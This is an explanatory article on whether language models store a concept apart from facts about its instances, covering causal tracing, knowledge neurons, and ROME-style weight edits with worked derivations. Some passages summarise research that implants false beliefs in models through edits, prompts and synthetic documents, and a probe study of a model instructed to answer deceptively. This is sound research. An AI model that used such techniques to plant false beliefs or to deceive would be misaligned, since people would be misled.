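# Whether language models can store and change a concept separately from the facts about its instances

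## What it would mean for a concept to be stored apart from its facts

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a very large body of text to predict how a text continues. In the process it learns a lot about categories, such as what a mammal is, which animals are mammals, and what mammals have in common. This information is stored in the model's weights, which are billions of numbers. There is no table to look it up in, so researchers have to work out by experiment how the weights store it. They don't yet know whether a model stores a category as a single thing that it uses whenever it answers a question about a member, or whether it has learned thousands of separate statements that happen to agree.

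The question matters in practice because retraining a large model is expensive, and people who want to correct one would rather change only a few weights. If the model stored a category as a single thing, one correction could replace thousands of corrections to separate statements. *Editing Conceptual Knowledge for Large Language Models* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the idea with Camelidae, the family of the llama and the alpaca. A person who accepts a new definition of the family can conclude at once that the llama no longer belongs to it, even if nobody has mentioned llamas.

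### The parts of a concept

Another example from Wang and colleagues is "publisher". The concept has a name, "publisher", and a definition, "company that prints and distributes pressed goods or electronic media". Its instances are the particular things that fall under it, such as Victoria University Press in New Zealand. An instance is related to its concept by membership, as in "Victoria University Press is a publisher". In their notation, a concept consists only of a name and a definition, and an instance either belongs to it or does not.

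Much of what a model can state about publishers concerns their properties, which are things generally true of a category's members but not part of its definition or claims about what belongs to it. For example, publishers sign contracts with authors and send out review copies. Other facts about an instance don't depend on its category, such as Victoria University Press being in Wellington. These facts should stay the same however the model's concept of "publisher" changes.

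In research on models, the word "concept" can have a broader meaning. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of methods for studying the internals of neural networks, defines a concept as any "distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge". This includes the colour red and even units for which people have no word. A category with a name, a definition and a set of instances is narrower, so a finding about "concepts" in the broad sense may not apply to it.

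Psychologists have also had trouble with the word "concept". The entry on concepts in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science distinguishes the mental representation that refers to birds, for example, from the body of information a person uses to classify birds and make inferences about them. Early theories took that information to be a definition. Later ones proposed a prototype (the features birds typically have), a few remembered examples, or a small theory of what makes something a bird. Experiments supported several of these, each on different occasions, and the entry concludes that people have no single body of information that they use for all their thinking about a category. A language model may work quite differently from a person, but this finding is a reason not to assume that each word must have a single store of information behind it.

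The line between a definition and a property is also less clear than the list of parts suggests. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (1998) recounts an objection by W. V. Quine, who thought it arbitrary to single out some of a person's beliefs as the ones that define a concept, since people with different beliefs seem to share concepts. An experimenter who changes a definition faces this problem, because someone has to decide which other statements should change with it. Whether "publishers sign contracts with authors" should change is a judgement about publishers, which no measurement on the model can settle.

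### How a transformer produces an answer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers; Llama-2-7B, a small model from 2023 that many editing experiments use, has 32. A layer does not replace a vector. It adds to it:

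vector after the layer = vector before the layer + attention output + MLP output

Barez and colleagues describe this running sum, the residual stream, as a shared channel from which every component reads and to which every component writes. Attention moves information between positions. When a model processes "Victoria University Press is a", attention lets the vector at the final "a" take up information from the vectors at the three words of the name. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each position alone and computes

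W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

Here h is the incoming vector. The matrix W₁ turns it into a longer list, the nonlinear function σ suppresses some entries, and W₂ converts the rest into a vector that goes back into the stream. The terms b₁ and b₂ are constant offsets. One can think of this as a memory in which a pattern in h retrieves some content, and the survey lists fact retrieval among the things MLPs often do. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for each possible next token, and "publisher" should get a high probability.

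The matrices are weights, which stay the same for every text once training ends. The vectors are activations, which the model computes anew for each text. So there are two ways to give a model a new definition of "publisher". A weight edit makes targeted changes to some of the matrices. An in-context edit states the new definition in the prompt, which changes only the activations. Questions about storage concern the weights, although much of the evidence comes from activations.

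### Shared, separate and overlapping storage

Under the shared-storage hypothesis, the model computes facts about instances by reading one stored concept. Ross Quillian's Teachable Language Comprehender, an early computer model of human memory from the late 1960s, had this design. It stored "is yellow" with the canary and "has wings" one level up, with the bird, and followed the link between them to determine whether a canary has wings. Changing the entry for birds changed the answer for every bird at once, apart from exceptions such as the flightless penguin, which had their own notes.

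Separate storage means that a model holds a concept's definition, each instance's membership and each property as separate associations. This is plausible for a system that learns from text, because text contains many statements of each kind. The model may not even need a statement to learn some memberships. For example, a model that had only learned to link "Press" with "publisher" would correctly classify Victoria University Press as a publisher without using any definition.

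The hypothesis of overlapping storage is that different associations use the same weights. Barez and colleagues note that individual neurons often respond strongly to several concepts that look unrelated to a human reader. If the weights behind those neurons carry parts of many associations, changing one association will disturb others. This could be true whether or not the model reads a stored concept, so overlapping storage is compatible with either of the other two hypotheses.

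A model can use both shared and separate storage, but not for the same fact on the same route. It could store a famous publishing house's membership in a category as a separate association and infer an obscure one's membership from a description. It could also have both routes to the same fact, so changing only one would leave the other producing the old answer.

The hypotheses' predictions are easiest to see with a definition that is only partly new. Suppose an editor changes "publisher" to mean a company that prints and distributes musical scores. Under shared storage, the model should stop classifying Victoria University Press as a publisher but keep classifying Boosey & Hawkes, a music publisher in London, as one. Its general statements should also change, so that they describe publishers as signing contracts with composers. It should retain the fact that Victoria University Press issues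 books, because the edit changed only the definition of a publisher. Under separate storage, the model would reproduce the new definition but still list Victoria University Press as a publisher. Overlapping storage would add scattered changes. The model would stop classifying some companies as publishers whether or not they issue scores, and its answers about bookshops or printers might change too.

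If a model moves one instance to another concept, for example by coming to treat Victoria University Press as a brewery, shared storage predicts that it will also attribute brewers and a stock of malt to the press, without having been told about either. Separate storage predicts that only its answer to "what kind of organisation is it?" will change. Even under shared storage, the model would keep the facts it had learned about the press individually, such as the titles of particular books. A fair test therefore has to use questions about general properties that the training text is unlikely to have spelled out for this press.

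| Change | Shared storage | Separate storage | What overlapping storage adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) New definition of "publisher" | Members that no longer fit drop out and the rest stay; general statements follow | Only the definition changes | Scattered changes among members and related categories, whatever the new definition |
| (b) Victoria University Press becomes a brewery | It takes on the general properties of breweries; other publishers stay as they were | Only the "is a" answer changes | Similar presses drift along with it |
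| (c) An edit to an unrelated fact, such as the capital of Peru | No effect on publishers | No effect on publishers | Some answers about publishers change |
| (d) Erasure of "publisher" | Memberships and general properties go together; individual facts such as the address stay | Only the associations that the erasure targets go | Damage to neighbours such as "printer" or "bookshop" |

Propagation is the intended spread of an edit to whatever follows from it, and spillover is the unwanted effect on facts that do not follow from it. A simple count of changes can confuse the two. Instance Change, a measure in Wang and colleagues' ConceptEdit benchmark, is the share of a concept's old instances that the model no longer accepts after an edit to the definition. If a concept and its facts were stored separately but with considerable overlap, an edit could score well by removing instances at random.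 Under the musical definition, checking whether the model still accepts Boosey & Hawkes would help distinguish propagation from spillover, since it should remain an instance.

### Two readings of "separable"

A concept could be separable from its facts in two senses. The first is clean change, where changing the concept also changes what follows from it and damages nothing else. The second is independence, where the facts don't depend on the concept, so a new definition would leave them untouched.

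Clean change and independence require opposite results. Suppose that after an edit the model gives the new definition of "publisher" in any wording, but still counts Victoria University Press as one and answers every other question as before. This is the expected result if the definition is stored independently, but it is a failure of clean change because the consequences did not follow. Clean change needs shared storage with little overlap, while independence needs separate storage. Overlap can hide independence by making the facts change for reasons unrelated to the definition.

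The usual criteria for a good edit do not show whether a model stores a concept separately from the facts about its instances. *ALOE* (2026), a paper on a new editing method, requires that the model produce the new fact when asked, do so when the request is reworded, and keep its unrelated behaviour unchanged. An editor could meet all three criteria without changing which instances belong to a concept. The paper also reports that edits made with current methods disturb other facts about the same subject and damage knowledge beyond their intended scope (spillover), and fail to update facts that the new one implies (missing propagation).

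On either reading, the result should hold across paraphrases, across contexts and through further training. Paraphrase is the least demanding of these tests, and models can fail tests that are not much harder. In *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026) asked models about direction, distance and topology among districts in the United Kingdom. They paired each question with its opposite, such as whether one place is east of another and whether it is west of it, and counted a model as consistent only when it got both right. Models had moderate accuracy on multiple-choice questions but low consistency on the pairs. If a model's answer to whether Victoria University Press is a publisher changes with the wording, an experimenter has little to edit.

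There are harsher tests of whether an edit holds across contexts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted false facts in a model, for instance that cakes bake at 450°F. They then instructed the model to answer from first principles, asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had a second model argue against it over four turns. Edits can also fail under much milder conditions. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (2026) describes edited memories as prone to fail on new cases or to revert to the old answer under interference.

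Barez and colleagues point out that a capability can persist through further training while the components that carry it change. A model might classify publishers correctly throughout a training run even as different weights became responsible for doing so. Its correct answers would not show that the concept was still stored in the same place, and an edit to the original weights would miss the ones now responsible.

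### Probing and intervening

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations. It might take the vector at the end of "Victoria University Press" and learn to predict whether the name belongs to a publisher. If it does well on names outside its training set, the activations carry information about which names are publishers. That information may come from surface cues, such as the word "Press", and a flexible enough probe can find patterns in noise. The standard precaution is to train a second probe on random labels and subtract its accuracy from that of the first.

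Even a clean probing result shows only that the information is present. Barez and colleagues mention that it may be left over from earlier processing and that no later layer uses it. A probe for "publisher" should also succeed whether the concept and its facts are stored together, separately or with any amount of overlap, so its success cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

Researchers can measure the difference between information being present in a model and the model using it. *Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) examines a probe that reads truthfulness from the activations of Google's Gemma-2-9B-Instruct while the model is instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. The researchers broke the activations down with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite activations as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.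 They then ranked the features twice, by how closely each lined up with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to it. Only 12 features appeared in the top 100 of both lists. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 that ranked high only on the probe list and 1 per cent for 16 random ones. When the researchers ranked features on one half of the data and tested on the other, the gap between the first two groups shrank, to 12 per cent against 8.5. The features that ranked high only on the probe list therefore had some effect, but alignment with the probe was a poor guide to what drove the answer.

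*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions between what a probe can read from activations and what affects a model's answer. In the middle layers of image models that count objects, swapping activations changed answers even where a probe could recover little about the count. In the last layer, a probe could still read the count from some activations, but swapping them no longer affected the answer.

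Removing a feature or swapping an activation is an intervention that changes something inside the model to see how the output changes. A weight edit intervenes on the store itself, because it changes the matrices that every later question passes through. It can therefore affect the answers to questions nobody had in mind when making the edit. The storage hypotheses predict different answers to those questions, which makes an edit a stronger test than a probe.

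This test is less conclusive when the edit doesn't affect instances. If changing the definition of "publisher" leaves the model's answers about Victoria University Press unchanged, the concept may be stored separately, or the edit may have been too weak. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, studied two widely used editing methods, ROME and MEMIT, and found that the old fact is mostly still there after the edit. They trained a single mask that switches off a small part of the edited weights, 10 per cent of one layer in the case of ROME on GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model from 2019. On edits not used to train the mask, it made the model prefer the original answer again 82 per cent of the time. They think the edit writes an exaggerated signal that later layers pay too much attention to, which overrides the old fact without erasing it. If the old definition of "publisher"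 also survives an edit, even a model with perfectly shared storage could keep using it to answer questions about instances, and the result would look just like separate storage.

A comparison by Slocum and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They used three methods to give Meta's Llama 3.3 70B the same 24 false facts. With AlphaEdit, a more recent relative of ROME, the model mostly failed to apply a fact in related tasks. With convincing prompts, it applied the fact but abandoned it when challenged. After training on about 40,000 synthetic documents that took the false fact for granted, it applied the fact and maintained it when challenged, except when the fact was as absurd as an inverse-cube law of gravity. All three methods started from the same model, so AlphaEdit's poor results on related tasks cannot simply reflect how that model stores things.

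The success of the documents is also hard to interpret. They described a whole world in which the false fact was true, with supporting background and implications, so they may have taught some consequences one by one, as separate storage would require. But some of the tests were several steps removed from the false fact, such as an estimate of what bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment, and the documents seem unlikely to have covered all of those.

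A successful edit also doesn't show where the fact was stored. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used a standard tracing method to locate 652 facts in the layers of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. They then compared those layers with the layers at which edits to the facts worked, and found almost no relationship. An edit can evidently override a fact by changing a different part of the network from the one that stores it.

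The most telling result would be an edit to a concept that affects only some of its instances. Suppose an edit targeted only the definition of "publisher", using material that mentioned no instances, and the model then stopped classifying book presses as publishers but kept classifying music publishers that way. This would be hard to explain if the concept were stored separately from the facts about its instances.

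## Where a model keeps facts and definitions

Researchers locate a fact in a model by finding where in the computation the activations begin to encode it. They then infer that the weights just before that point supplied the fact. The best-known method is causal tracing, which Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*.

### Causal tracing

A researcher runs the model three times on the same prompt, such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

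1. **Clean run.** The model processes the prompt normally, and the researcher records every activation and the probability of "Seattle".
2. **Corrupted run.** The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" before the first layer. The model loses track of which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. **Restored run.** The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researcher overwrites the corrupted activation with the clean one. The rest of the computation continues from there.

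If one restored activation brings the answer back, it must carry much of what the noise destroyed. Two differences measure this:

total effect = P(answer in clean run) − P(answer in corrupted run)

indirect effect = P(answer in restored run) − P(answer in corrupted run)

In an example from Hase and colleagues, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run. If restoring one activation raised it to 0.4, that activation's indirect effect would be 0.399. Repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of where the fact passes through the model. The map is rather coarse because researchers often restore several adjacent layers at once to get a clear signal.

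Meng and colleagues averaged these maps over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average, and restoring a single activation at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. Last-layer activations at the end of the prompt also had large effects, which was expected because the model's prediction is computed from them. The peak in the middle layers at the subject's last token was new. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Restoring an activation in a low layer no longer helped when the researchers froze the MLPs at that token in their corrupted state, while freezing attention caused no similar loss.

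They concluded that the middle MLPs act as a key-value memory. The vector at the end of a name is the key, the MLPs output properties learned for that name, and attention in higher layers copies the result to the end of the prompt. The editing methods ROME and MEMIT, which rewrite MLP weights, are based on this account.

This picture is consistent with more than one way of storing concepts. The model could store the concept separately for each instance, so that "Victoria University Press" is a key whose values include "is a publisher" as well as "is in Wellington". Or instances could share storage, with the MLPs outputting a vector for publishers in general that later layers use to compute what the press does. Tracing facts about instances cannot distinguish the two, so researchers also have to trace the concept itself.

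### Tracing "publisher"

Wang and colleagues tried this in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with three prompts. They corrupted the instance's name in "[instance] is a type of" and averaged the results over the instances of "publisher". They corrupted the concept's name in "The definition of [concept] is". The third prompt, "Whether [instance] is a type of [concept]", contained both names.

The instance prompt gave a map much like Meng and colleagues' map, with strong effects from MLPs at the name and from attention near the end. With the definition prompt, both MLPs and attention mattered early on. When the instance and the concept appeared together, the largest attention effects moved to roughly the first ten of the model's 32 layers. Wang and colleagues think this could explain why editing methods that target MLPs change a definition more easily than they change which instances belong to it.

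This evidence is limited because the paper shows maps for only two of the benchmark's 452 concepts, "publisher" and, in an appendix, "school". Both are kinds of organisation, and many of their instances have names that reveal the category. It is unknown whether maps for "mammal" or "skyscraper" would look the same.

Separate maps also can't show whether the two prompts lead to the same stored concept, even with more concepts. The prompts start from different words, so their early steps have to differ however the model stores facts and definitions. The model has to interpret "publisher" in one and work out what "Victoria University Press" is in the other. If storage is shared, the two computations would reach the same stored concept later.

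Tracing locates a single fact in at least two places, depending on whether the subject or the relation is corrupted. In *Does Knowledge Localization Hold True?*, Wei, Yu and colleagues (2024) traced 1,207 facts in GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, putting the noise on the words for the relation ("is located in") instead of the subject. With this change, the important components were higher MLPs and attention in the middle and upper layers.

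Wei and colleagues then used ROME to edit facts in GPT-J, aiming some edits at the relation and others at the entity. The relation edits succeeded on every relation test but on only 31 per cent of the entity tests. The entity edits succeeded on nearly all the entity tests and on 91 per cent of the relation tests. The researchers conclude that models store entities and relations separately. The 31 per cent score supports this, but the 91 per cent score doesn't fit it well. A safer conclusion is that the two kinds of edit are not interchangeable.

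### Knowledge neurons and entity cells

Other researchers have looked for individual neurons instead of layers. In 2022 Damai Dai and colleagues argued that a fact depends on a few "knowledge neurons" in the MLPs. They scored each neuron by raising its activation step by step from zero to its normal value and adding up how strongly the probability of the correct answer responded. Switching off the highest-scoring neurons made that answer less likely.

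Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, applied the method to grammar. In BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, they found one neuron for singular determiners ("this", "that") and another for plural ones ("these", "those"). They could localise grammar about as easily as facts, and in the same layers. But suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often goes with plural nouns but doesn't require one. The neuron seemed to respond to which words occur together, not to the grammatical rule. Suppression also changed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical form. A supposed "publisher" neuron would need the same scrutiny, since it might respond to words that often appear near publishers' names.

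A more basic difficulty is that the neurons linked to a fact change with its wording. In *Knowledge Localization*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024) located the neurons for several paraphrases of each fact and calculated what share of them appeared for more than one paraphrase. In LLaMA3-8B, 77 per cent of facts fell below the researchers' threshold for consistency under all three localisation methods, with an average overlap of about 3 per cent. Even among the facts that passed, the average overlap was below 20 per cent, so most of the neurons found for them appeared for only one paraphrase.

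Erasing the neurons for one wording of an inconsistent fact hardly affected the other wordings. Erasing those for all the wordings worked better, but it roughly doubled the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text. Chen and colleagues propose that neurons are tied to questions more than to facts, and that attention selects the neurons needed for each question. If this also holds for definitions, "the definition of publisher is" and "when we talk about a publisher, we mean" may depend on partly different neurons. An experimenter who edits the neurons for one phrasing would then not necessarily have found where the model stores the definition.

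The best evidence for neat localisation concerns named entities. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched for neurons that respond consistently to one entity whatever the prompt asks about it, using 200 well-known people, places and other things. In Qwen2.5-7B, the top neuron for 99 per cent of them was in the first six of 28 layers. Reversing the sign of the Barack Obama neuron and tripling its strength cut the model's recall of facts about him to 12 per cent of normal on their scale, but barely changed its recall of facts about Donald Trump. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

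The researchers also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron at that position. A right answer then appeared among the model's top five next tokens 63 per cent of the time for questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 2 per cent when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which inflates the result, and they started from the average vector for an entity, so the neuron did not have to produce the answer by itself. Effects in the other model families were much weaker.

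These results are compatible with those of Chen and colleagues if a model recognises an entity's name in one place and recalls facts about the entity in many. Yona and colleagues describe the neurons as access points to the facts, not as the place where the facts are stored. Suppressing one of these neurons cuts off everything about the entity at once, including its category, so it can't show how the model stores the category.

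Some entities share an access point. In Yona and colleagues' list of neurons, Madrid and the football club Atlético de Madrid have the same neuron, as do Japan and the Empire of Japan. Editing a shared neuron would probably affect both entities, which is the kind of side effect to expect if storage overlaps.

### Editing where the fact is not

Hase and colleagues found almost no link in GPT-J between where tracing located a fact and where edits to it worked best, even though the two should match if tracing finds the weights that store the fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in how well ROME edits worked, and adding each fact's tracing result raised this only to 94.8 per cent. ROME and MEMIT usually edit layers 4 to 9. Tracing placed many facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing layers 4 to 9 still worked for those facts.

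ROME's average score was above 96 per cent at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But the result was the same when the researchers measured success on paraphrases and on neighbouring facts. They also tried erasing facts, strengthening them, and making the model give the right answer when noise was added to the subject of the prompt, a task designed to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Across all the tasks and editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2 per cent of the variation.

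An edit to one layer can override a fact stored in another. Hase and colleagues suggest this is possible because "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". If so, tracing can correctly show where the activations carry a fact and still be a poor guide to where to change it.

The inference also fails in the opposite direction, from a successful edit to a storage location. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a model with 1,024 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers). Earlier work had picked out 16 heads with probes, and a simple intervention on them made answers more truthful, while the same intervention on random heads did little. But when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set, random heads did as well as the chosen ones. They also tested 24 random heads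 one at a time, and for five of them, editing that head alone worked as well as training across the whole model. Truthfulness is a general tendency, not a fact, so facts might behave differently. Still, a successful edit to the definition of "publisher" would be weak evidence that the edited weights had stored that definition.

### Several routes to one fact

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) offer an explanation for the mismatch in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. They asked which layers have to process a name before the model can state the fact, rather than where the fact is stored. Their main example is the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", with the answer "German".

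They began by finding the layer at which the model finishes processing Merkel's name. To do this, they copied the activation at her name after a given layer into all the higher layers, so that those layers could not process it further. They took the lowest layer at which the model still answered "German" as the endpoint.

They then searched for layers below that point that the model did not need. They ran a second prompt about Bill Gates, whose mother tongue is English, and inserted its activations at the layers they wanted to skip, while passing Merkel's vector directly from one chosen layer to the next. If the model still answered "German", it had not needed the skipped layers. At each step the search took the longest jump that worked, for instance from the initial vector to layer 4 and from there to layer 8. They then repeated the search without requiring the path to end where the first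 one did, to see whether later layers could do the same processing.

They did this for 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Average layer at which work on the name ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average path length, counting the initial vector | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Paths that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative path | 80.1% | 82.7% |
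| Average length of the alternative path | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Average layer at which the alternative path ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

The strongest evidence is for redundancy. About four facts in five had another path, usually longer and deeper. For around a third of the facts, the researchers could join the start of one path to the end of the other and still get the right answer. These figures are probably underestimates, since the search took only the longest jump each time and missed other combinations. The term "non-contiguous" fits Qwen better than Llama, where two thirds of the paths used every layer up to their endpoint.

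A single vector often did not hold the whole fact either. Hochman and colleagues took the vector from the end of the path, inserted it into all the higher layers, and replaced everything below with activations from the other prompt. Llama then failed on 44.5 per cent of facts and Qwen on 56 per cent. For those facts, the models also needed information that had left the name at an earlier layer.

On their account, an edit works if it changes a step that the computation has to pass through, whether or not the weights at that step hold the fact. This would explain why ROME succeeds at layers where tracing finds little. The explanation is plausible but untested, because they ran no edits.

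Their claim that models store each fact across several layers is less secure. They acknowledge that a necessary layer may extract the fact, prepare the name's vector for extraction, or put the result into a usable form. Only a layer that extracts the fact stores any of it. Some of the early layers might just be combining "Angela" and "Merkel" into one person. Hochman and colleagues looked for a point on the path where the model could reproduce the full name from the vector, and found one for only 13 per cent of facts in Llama and 9 per cent in Qwen. So recognition may not be a distinct step in these models, which would fit Yona and colleagues' weaker results outside Qwen2.5.

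It is also unclear whether a model ever uses the alternative paths when nobody interferes with it. Other experiments show that at least some compensation happens without a researcher building the alternative path. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) reports that when researchers disabled an attention layer in a language model, a later attention layer contributed more to the answer and made up part of the loss. MLPs that normally counteracted the disabled layer also did so less strongly.

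This compensation is called self-repair, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure it. Suppose an attention head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the right answer, but disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2. The rest of the model has made up about 0.3. The estimate depends on how one disables the component. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) treats setting an activation to zero and setting it to its average as different doses of the same intervention, and notes that the choice affects which components appear to matter.

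Self-repair makes negative results hard to interpret. Suppose a researcher disabled the components that tracing identifies for the definition of "publisher", and the model still classified Victoria University Press as a publisher. The model might store that fact separately from the definition, or it might have used other components to reach the same concept.

### What a location can show about storage

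Storage is shared only if the definition and all the memberships depend on some of the same weights. Knowing which layers they are in is not enough to determine this. A layer of LLaMA-2-7B has about 200 million weights and helps to recall many unrelated facts, so the definition and the memberships could be in the same layer without sharing weights. They could also be found in different layers and still share weights, since the computations start from different words and may meet later. The maps that Wang and colleagues made for "publisher" are therefore to be expected whether storage is shared or separate.

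Localisation provides better evidence about overlap. Two entities can share an access neuron, and erasing every neuron linked to one fact causes general damage. Both findings suggest that different associations use the same weights, but they do not help to choose between shared and separate storage.

A more direct experiment would move activations between prompts. A researcher could state in one prompt that a publisher is a company that prints musical scores, record the activation at the word "publisher", and insert it into a second prompt with the question "Is Victoria University Press a publisher?" If the answer changed to no, while the answer for Boosey & Hawkes stayed yes, the model would be using its representation of the concept to determine membership. None of the tracing studies above included this experiment. Even that result would apply only to questions that name the concept, because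 a model might complete "Victoria University Press is a" with "publisher" without using the definition.

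## How a weight edit works and which other facts it changes

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) changes a fact by adding a correction to one matrix in one MLP. The model uses that matrix for every token, so the correction can also alter other facts. A short calculation shows how strongly the correction affects each one, so we can predict how an edit to "publisher" could change the model's facts about Victoria University Press.

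### Keys and values

Meng and colleagues treat W₂, the second matrix in the MLP formula given earlier, as a memory. Its input, σ(W₁h + b₁), is the key, k, and its output, W₂k, is the value, v, which goes into the residual stream. From here on, W means W₂. To change a fact, an editor needs the key at which the model looks it up, k*, and a value that would lead to the new answer, v*.

Suppose the edit changes the Space Needle's location in the model to Paris. ROME computes the key k* at the last token of "Space Needle" in a middle layer. The key varies somewhat with the words before the name, so ROME averages it over 50 short random prefixes.

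To find v*, the editor leaves the weights alone, replaces the MLP's output at the name with a trial vector z, and adjusts z by gradient descent. The loss has two parts:

loss(z) = −log P("Paris" | prompt, z) + KL(completions of "Space Needle is a" with z ‖ the same completions before the edit)

The first part falls as "Paris" becomes more likely. The second is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It penalises changes to the model's predictions about what the subject is, so that the model still describes the Space Needle as a tower after the edit changes its location to Paris.

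The second part of ROME's loss holds the model's completion of "[subject] is a" steady. That makes sense when the edit changes a landmark's location, but it interferes with edits that concern a category. If the edit is "Victoria University Press is a brewery", the first part of the loss rewards changing the same completion that the second part preserves. A new definition of "publisher" has a similar problem, since many definitions begin with "a publisher is a". An editor can reduce the weight of the second part, but ROME in its original form penalizes both kinds of edit.

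### Deriving the update

Let the columns of a matrix K be the keys the layer already handles, and the columns of V the values that belong to them. ROME assumes that training has made W the best least-squares fit between the two, which means that

WKKᵀ = VKᵀ

The edited matrix W′ should fit the old pairs as closely as possible while returning exactly v* for k*:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k* = v*

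This is a standard constrained minimisation. Introducing a vector of Lagrange multipliers, Λ, and setting the derivative to zero gives

W′KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Now subtract the first equation from this one and write C for KKᵀ:

(W′ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

C is symmetric, so multiplying by its inverse gives the ROME update:

W′ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The constraint determines Λ. Applying W′ to k* has to produce v*, so

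Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*)ᵀk*)

The denominator is a single number, so Λ points in the direction of v* − Wk*, the difference between the value the editor wants and the value the layer currently returns. Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text because nobody has a list of all the keys a layer handles.

### How much of the change reaches another fact

Suppose the model looks up some other fact with the key k. The edit changes the value for that fact by

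W′k − Wk = (v* − Wk*) × (k*ᵀC⁻¹k) / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

The fraction on the right is the share of the edit that the other fact receives. In the simplest case, C is the identity matrix and both keys have length 1, so the share is the cosine of the angle between the keys. If the cosine is 0.6, the other fact receives 60 per cent of the change, and if the keys are at right angles, it receives none.

In a real model C is not the identity, and the difference matters. Take two keys with three numbers each:

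k* = (√0.6, √0.4, 0) and k = (√0.6, 0, √0.4)

The keys k* and k both have length 1, their cosine is 0.6, and they overlap only in the first direction. Suppose this direction is common in ordinary text, so that C has a 6 for it and a 1 for each of the other two. Then k*ᵀC⁻¹k is 0.6/6 = 0.1, and k*ᵀC⁻¹k* is 0.1 + 0.4 = 0.5, so the share of the edit that reaches k falls to 20 per cent. If the first direction is rare, with 0.25 in place of the 6, the share rises to 2.4/2.8, or about 86 per cent. ROME mostly ignores features that two keys share with everything else and spreads the edit along the unusual features they share. Two small university presses might well share such features.

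A share of 60 per cent means that 60 per cent of the edit carries over to another fact, not that the model has a 60 per cent chance of getting that fact wrong. Suppose the edit lowers the score of "Seattle" relative to "Paris" by 10 points for the Space Needle, and later layers pass on the change in proportion. For another Seattle landmark with a 60 per cent share, "Seattle" would lose 6 points relative to "Paris". If "Seattle" had been ahead by 4 points, the model would now put that landmark in Paris too, but if it had been ahead by 8, the answer would still be "Seattle", with a lead of only 2. Later layers are not linear, so the real effect could be larger or smaller.

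Facts about the edited subject are a special case. In these models, a token takes in information only from the tokens before it, so the key at the end of "The Space Needle" is the same whether the text continues "is in", "opened in" or "was designed by". All of these prompts so receive the full change. If the model still recalls the architect and the opening date after the edit, it is because v* happens to leave them readable for the later layers.

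The formula also explains why ROME's edits work in only one direction. As Meng and colleagues point out, "The Space Needle is the iconic landmark in Seattle" and "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" need separate edits. In the second case, the model has to answer before the name has appeared, so the key for the name plays no part. By the same reasoning, an edit that makes the model call Victoria University Press a brewery should do little to stop the model from listing it when asked for examples of publishers.

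### An edit at the word "publisher"

An editor who wants to change the definition of "publisher" would take the key k* from the last token of that word. The word doesn't occur in the prompt "Victoria University Press is a", so the edit can affect this prompt only to the extent that the keys at tokens such as "Press" overlap with k*. The question "Is Victoria University Press a publisher?" does contain the word, so the edited layer writes most of the new value at that word, and attention can carry it to the answer.

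An edit could easily change the answer to one prompt but not the other, even though both seem to test the same membership. A changed answer to the yes-or-no question therefore wouldn't prove that the model had reclassified the press. The edit would also apply much of the new value to a sentence about a newspaper's publisher resigning, even though "publisher" has a different sense there.

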